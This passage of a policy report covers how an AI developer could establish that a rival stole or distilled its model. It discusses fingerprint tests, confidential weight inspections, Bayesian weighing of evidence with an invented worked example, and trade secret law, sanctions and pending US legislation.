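*FIT-Print* (2025) proposes fingerprints that match only if a model gives particular answers chosen in advance, not just any wrong answer. That makes false claims harder, but Zhang and colleagues, who developed SELF, point out that even these fingerprints can sometimes match unrelated models. Liu and colleagues attacked only image models, but text fingerprints made by optimising nonsense strings, such as LLMPrint's, may have a similar weakness, so a tester should check them in the same way.

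### Publishing the weights or a technical report

An accused company can publish its weights and let the accuser run independence tests on them in private. This helps only if the published model is the one the service runs, and it doesn't rule out distillation. Publishing also gives the model away permanently, which is a serious loss for a company that sells access to it.

A technical report is easier to provide but is weaker evidence, because the company can describe a training run that never happened or leave out where some of the data came from. The report does commit the company to details that others can check, such as the chip hours DeepSeek reported for V3. A false report would also be risky if an inspector could later compare it with the company's files.

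Publishing checkpoints and the exact order of the training data is much more convincing. Choi and colleagues could test the Pythia models without special access because Pythia's developers had published both. A company could also run Kuditipudi and colleagues' training-order test on its own model, using its data order. A match would show that the model had trained on that data, but a stolen copy could also match after enough further training on the same data.

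### Inspection without exposing secrets

Zhang and colleagues envision a trusted third party that gets temporary access to both models' weights. Choi and colleagues suggest doing such work on a cluster that both sides trust and that is disconnected from outside networks. The companies could give the inspector hashes of their weights and data beforehand and supply the full files only inside the cluster. The accuser would have to submit its own model too, so the arrangement must protect both companies.

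An inspection could begin by comparing the weights, which takes little effort and might settle the question of direct copying. The inspector would also have to check that the submitted model is the one in use. To do this, the inspector could run the submitted model with the hidden instructions and settings of the company's service, send the same prompts to both, and compare the answers. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, some systems can also prove that a particular answer came from the model a company has committed to. Neither check would find a stolen model that the company used only internally.

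If the weights don't match but doubts remain, the inspector could repeat some of the training. If a run like Olmo 3's, which would cost $2.75 million, were divided into 1,000 equal segments, repeating ten of them would cost about $27,500. If 30% of the segments were false, ten chosen at random would all be genuine less than 3% of the time. The inspector should choose the segments only after the company has handed over hashes of the whole record.

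For a frontier model, the inspector may not have enough suitable chips to rerun even one segment. Choi and colleagues suggest letting the company rerun it on its own cluster while saving checkpoints more often. The inspector then picks a shorter segment between two of the new checkpoints, and they repeat this until the segment is short enough for the inspector to rerun independently.

The two companies would have to agree beforehand on what the inspector may report. The inspector could say whether the weights match, whether the selected segments passed, and how many of the accuser's logged answers appear in the training data, without disclosing the weights or the data. The accuser would have to accept these findings without seeing the underlying files, so both companies should help choose the inspector and the tests.

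## How should the signs be combined, and how much is enough for a court or government?

An accused company may refuse an inspection, so the accuser may have to persuade a judge or a government with the evidence it already has. That evidence is usually several signs, each of which fits more than one explanation. An investigator can combine them with Bayes' rule by giving each explanation a starting probability, multiplying it by the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

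### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An owner that has never released or licensed its model suspects a rival of stealing it. Before any tests, the investigator puts the probability of theft at 1%, distillation at 60%, independent training at 34% and a relay at 5%.

The rival's answers then match a text fingerprint. Suppose a stolen copy or a relay would match 95% of the time, a distilled model 50% and an independent one 2%. The 50% is the least certain figure, because the published error rates for such tests don't cover distilled models. Multiplying each starting probability by its match rate gives 0.0095 for theft, 0.30 for distillation, 0.0068 for independent training and 0.0475 for a relay. These add up to 0.3638, so the probability of theft is now 0.0095 ÷ 0.3638, or 2.6%.

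Next, the token probabilities from the rival's service match those of the owner's model. Suppose this would happen 90% of the time with a stolen copy or a relay and 0.1% of the time otherwise. Finally, an inspector disconnects the rival's computers from outside networks, and the model keeps working. Suppose this would happen only 1% of the time with a relay, perhaps through a hidden connection, and always otherwise.

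| Explanation | At the start | After the text match | After the probability match | After the network test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1% | 2.6% | 17% | 92% |
| Distillation | 60% | 82% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Independent training | 34% | 1.9% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Relay | 5% | 13% | 83% | 4.6% |

The probability match almost eliminates distillation, but a relay is still five times as likely as theft, as it was at the start, because neither of the first two tests distinguishes a relay from a stolen copy. The network test does, but running it first would have raised the probability of theft only from 1% to 1.05%, because distilled and independent models pass it too. The order of the tests doesn't change the final figure.

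An owner without an inspector could try a weaker version of the network test by checking whether the rival's service still gives matching answers while the owner's service is down.

### Where the starting odds come from

The 92% probability of theft depends heavily on the 1% starting probability. The same three results would have raised it to 54% if theft had started at 0.1%, with the difference going to distillation, and to 99% if theft had started at 10%.

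The starting probability of theft should reflect what the investigator knows apart from the tests, such as signs of a break-in, a former employee who joined the rival, or how well the owner protected its weights. If the text match measures the same resemblance that first aroused suspicion, the starting probability shouldn't include it, because that would count the same evidence twice. The owner and the accused will rarely agree on a starting probability. An expert witness would therefore do better to report how strongly each test favours one explanation over another and let the judge or jury decide how plausible theft was before the tests.

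### Signs that overlap

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if each one is calculated given the evidence already counted. Suppose the owner runs five text fingerprints and all match. Each match is 1.9 times as likely for a stolen copy as for a distilled model (95% to 50%), so multiplying all five would favour theft by a factor of about 25. But if all five detect the same thing, such as wrong answers learned from the owner's model, a distilled model that matches one will match the rest. The five matches together then favour theft by a factor of only 1.9.

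The worked example has a similar weakness. It assumes that 0.1% of distilled models would match the owner's token probabilities, but the distilled models that reach this test have already matched the text fingerprint, so they are presumably closer imitations than most. If 1% of them would match the probabilities too, the final probability of theft falls from 92% to 71%.

### Testing many suspects

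An owner that doesn't know who took its model may test every service it can find. Suppose it tests 200 services, of which 120 use models distilled from its own, 80 use independent models, and none uses a stolen copy. With the likelihoods above, about 60 of the distilled models and one or two of the independent ones would match the text fingerprint.

A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 200 services and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, each service would need a p-value below 0.00025 to be flagged. This would remove most accidental matches but not necessarily distilled models, because they do resemble the stolen model.

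The number of suspects also affects the starting probability. If the owner is certain that one of 200 equally likely services has its weights, each starts at 0.5%. A service that an informant named before the search would start much higher, so the same match would be stronger grounds for accusing it.

### A p-value is not the chance of innocence

In the example, an independent model would match the text fingerprint 2% of the time, so the match has a p-value of 0.02. The probability of theft after that match is 2.6%, so a lawyer would be wrong to tell the court that the rival has only a 2% chance of being innocent.

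The lawyer has made two mistakes. The first is ignoring distillation, which is far more likely than theft. The second is confusing the chance that an independent model would match with the chance that a matching model is independent, which statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy. If theft and independent training were the only possibilities, and the chance of theft was 1% before the match, there would still be a 68% chance after it that the rival had trained its model independently.

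An English murder case involved both this fallacy and the mistake of treating related events as independent. In 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark of killing her two baby sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. The paediatrician had squared the chance of one cot death, although brothers share genes and a home. Even a correct figure would not have been the chance that Clark was innocent, because double murders of infants are extremely rare too. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed some test results.

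### What an owner must prove in a US court

In an American civil case, the owner must show that its claim is more likely than not true. The evidence available before the network test would fall short, because it puts the probability of theft at only 17%. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and even a 92% probability would leave about a one-in-twelve chance of convicting an innocent company. Judges and juries don't normally put numbers on these standards, but the example shows how far apart they are.

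The main federal statute for a civil claim is the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA). It defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret (Tishler 2026, *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*). Tishler, a trade secret litigator, thinks frontier model weights "comfortably satisfy" this test, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* agrees.

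The owner must then prove misappropriation, which means acquiring the secret through improper means, or using or disclosing it without permission while knowing or having reason to know of its improper origin. Improper means include theft, bribery and electronic espionage. The rule about use covers a thief who distils a stolen model in private and sells only the student model. It can also apply to a company that innocently bought the weights from a thief but kept using them after the owner sent it convincing evidence of their origin.

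EACCNY, a transatlantic business group, says courts want to know exactly what the secret is, why its secrecy makes it valuable, and how the defendant improperly acquired, used or disclosed it. An owner can identify a weights file exactly but may struggle to prove how the defendant took or used it, since thieves seldom leave a record. Courts therefore often accept indirect evidence that the defendant had access to the secret and that the defendant's product is suspiciously similar to the owner's.

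Access here means access to the weights. Every customer has access to a model's answers, so similar answers prove little. An owner might instead show that an intruder copied files from its servers, or that an employee downloaded a checkpoint before joining the rival. Such records can be enough for a conviction without any analysis of a finished model. In early 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to news reports quoted by Currier. The case was about documents Ding had copied, which he argued didn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

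A defendant can reply that it developed the same thing independently or worked it out by reverse engineering, both of which the DTSA allows. A company that trained its own model could support the first defence with its training records. It wouldn't necessarily have to prove the defence. Under California's similar law, a state appeals court held in *Sargent Fletcher v. Able* (2003) that the burden of proving misappropriation stays with the owner throughout. Reverse engineering is hardly a believable explanation for a match across a whole frontier model. Researchers have recovered the last layer of some commercial models from outside, but nobody has publicly recovered all the weights of one.

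### Getting a court to order inspection

To start a case, the owner needs only enough facts to make its claim plausible. It can then ask the defendant for evidence in a process called discovery. A judge who thought the evidence justified an inspection could order the defendant to produce its weights for comparison, after considering how relevant they were and how much harm disclosure might do. Courts already let only outside lawyers and experts see secret source code, often on a computer with no network connection, and they could treat weights the same way.

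In the worked example, the probability match leaves a 99% chance that the rival is either running the owner's weights or relaying queries to the owner's service. That would be a good argument for an inspection, though it would not win the case. If a company disobeys an order to produce its weights, the judge can treat the disputed facts as established. If it deliberately deletes them, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the weights would have hurt its case.

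These powers are weaker against a company with no people or property in the United States. The DTSA can apply to conduct abroad if somebody furthered the misappropriation in the United States, and copying weights from an American server would probably qualify. But China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give foreign courts data stored in China unless the government approves. An American court could still rule against a Chinese company that withheld its weights, although the stolen model's owner might struggle to collect damages.

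### Why distillation fits this law less well

Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), that distillation is not model theft. A distiller gets only answers the owner chose to provide, and any customer could get similar ones, so they are hard to call secret. Sokhansanj concludes that a trade secret claim against the distillation the companies have described is "very unlikely" to succeed.

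Copyright doesn't help the owner much either. Distillation doesn't copy the model's code, and American law protects a model's answers only if a human contributed enough to them.

The main precedent on the other side is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 appeals court decision about a company that compared life insurance prices. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public website in four days. Each quote was freely available, but the court held that taking so many by bot could be improper, because no human could have gathered that many. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj replies that the case concerned a private database and copied software code, neither of which is at issue in distillation.

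The legal newsletter Legal Layer argues in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* that distillers can lose the protection for reverse engineering. In its view, that protection belongs to someone who buys a product and takes it apart, while an API customer has agreed not to train a competing model on the answers. Knowingly breaking that agreement would defeat the defence, and using fake accounts would turn the conduct into misappropriation. The DTSA's text contains no exception for contracts that forbid reverse engineering, so a court would have to read one into the statute. Legal Layer also concedes that *Compulife* is "not a clean fit". The people scraping quotes in that case were rebuilding a database record by record, whereas a distiller estimates how a model behaves.

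Sokhansanj has the better argument about ordinary answers, but not necessarily about hidden reasoning. In July 2026, Sokhansanj accepted that the case would be different if distillers could get private reasoning traces, but saw no evidence that they could. The following month, researchers showed that the traces could be extracted, and Anthropic and OpenAI then accused Chinese companies of extracting them. An owner that encrypts its traces can argue that they are secret and that a rival got them by defeating a safeguard. Even if a court agreed, the rival would have taken the traces, not the weights.

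American courts have not settled whether tricking a model into revealing hidden text counts as improper means. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, raised the question in a lawsuit against a competitor, but dropped its trade secret claim after the competitor challenged it, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. Its breach of contract claim survived.

Contract law is the more obvious remedy for distillation, since the leading companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. The owner must still connect the accounts used to collect the answers to the rival, and show what harm resulted. Tishler points out that a defendant could say it used the answers only to test its own model. A company caught with another's secret weights would have no comparable excuse, because it could have tested the original through the API.

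Anti-hacking law might also apply. Breaking a website's terms alone is generally not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, particularly since the Supreme Court read the statute narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). But Sokhansanj thinks a distiller could be liable if it used false accounts or other people's credentials to get back in after the owner blocked it. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, similarly holds that the legal position depends on how the distiller accessed the teacher model and what limits applied to that access.

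### The EU and China

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive is broadly similar to American law. It allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, but Legal Layer notes that a contract can forbid reverse engineering. Stolen weights would therefore be a clearer case than distillation in Europe too. Distillation may also raise a question under EU copyright law, which lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for data unless the owner has opted out. That permission would not cover material obtained with fraudulent credentials. Many European courts also require much less disclosure of evidence from the opposing party than American ones do, so an owner may need stronger evidence before it sues.

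On paper, Chinese law is more favourable to an owner in one respect. Since 2019, its Anti-Unfair Competition Law has shifted the burden of proof to the accused once the owner gives preliminary evidence that it protected the secret, that the accused had access to it, and that the two sides' information is substantially the same. The accused can still defend itself by proving independent development or reverse engineering. But an American company might doubt its chances in a Chinese court, since China's Ministry of Commerce publicly sided with the accused companies in the statement that CSET translated.

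### What a government needs

A government can act on evidence that the accused never sees. The United States has two main tools for this. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell it. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can freeze a company's American property and forbid Americans to deal with it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that both decisions rest on undisclosed records, which often include classified intelligence.

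| Decision | How certain must the decision-maker be? | Can the evidence stay secret from the accused? |
|---|---|---|
| Public attribution by an agency | No legal standard | Yes |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | Yes |
| IEEPA sanctions | A reasonable basis, which courts review with deference | Yes, and a judge can read classified parts in private |
| Civil judgment for the owner | More likely than not | The accused's lawyers normally see it |
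| Criminal conviction | Beyond a reasonable doubt | No |

The government also doesn't have to decide exactly what a company did. In the worked example, even after the probability match, there is an 83% chance that the rival is only running a relay, in which case a court claim for stolen weights would be mistaken. An official who considers both theft and a secret relay contrary to the national interest could act without deciding between them.

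Public attributions often express probability in words. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies distilled American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they state the distillation as a fact. A House committee had earlier called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage*. If the committee meant what the agencies mean by "very likely", it could have been up to 20% unsure. That much doubt might be acceptable for a warning to American companies but not for a criminal conviction.

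Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a new accusation contains new evidence. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China jointly reported that much of China's apparent progress in AI relies on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees drew on classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex. They also relied partly on the September advisory, so the report is not a fully independent confirmation of it.

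### American measures so far

The White House promised in April 2026 to share information about distillation with American companies and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. By mid-October it had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu was already on the list.

The measures that have had the most visible effect don't require proof against any particular company. AI developers can block an account on suspicion alone. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who says better safeguards against distillation have helped to delay Zhipu's next flagship model. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing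 power through data centres abroad, whether or not those companies have distilled anything.

Congress is considering measures aimed specifically at distillation. A bipartisan bill would have NIST, a federal standards agency, write guidance on countering it (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) goes further. As introduced, it would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks", then publish a list of them. Officials would vote on adding newly identified attackers to the Entity List, and the president could impose IEEPA sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 in April. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a page that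 tracks the bill, shows no vote by the full House.

The bill would let officials infer a company's purpose from circumstances such as the number and pattern of its requests, its use of coordinated accounts, and whether the requests fit another model's development schedule. These signs could help separate distillation from ordinary use, although a company testing its own model might show some of them too. The government's report to Congress could have a classified annex, and officials could not publish an owner's confidential information without permission. Just Security still expects the bill to put more evidence on the public record than sanctions normally do, including how much each company's models depend on distillation.

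Despite its title, the bill as introduced may not cover the theft of a model's weights. It defines an attack in terms of "querying" a model, and a thief who copies the weights from a server doesn't need to query the model. The government could still prosecute that thief under the Economic Espionage Act, or impose sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who steal or knowingly benefit from significant American trade secrets.
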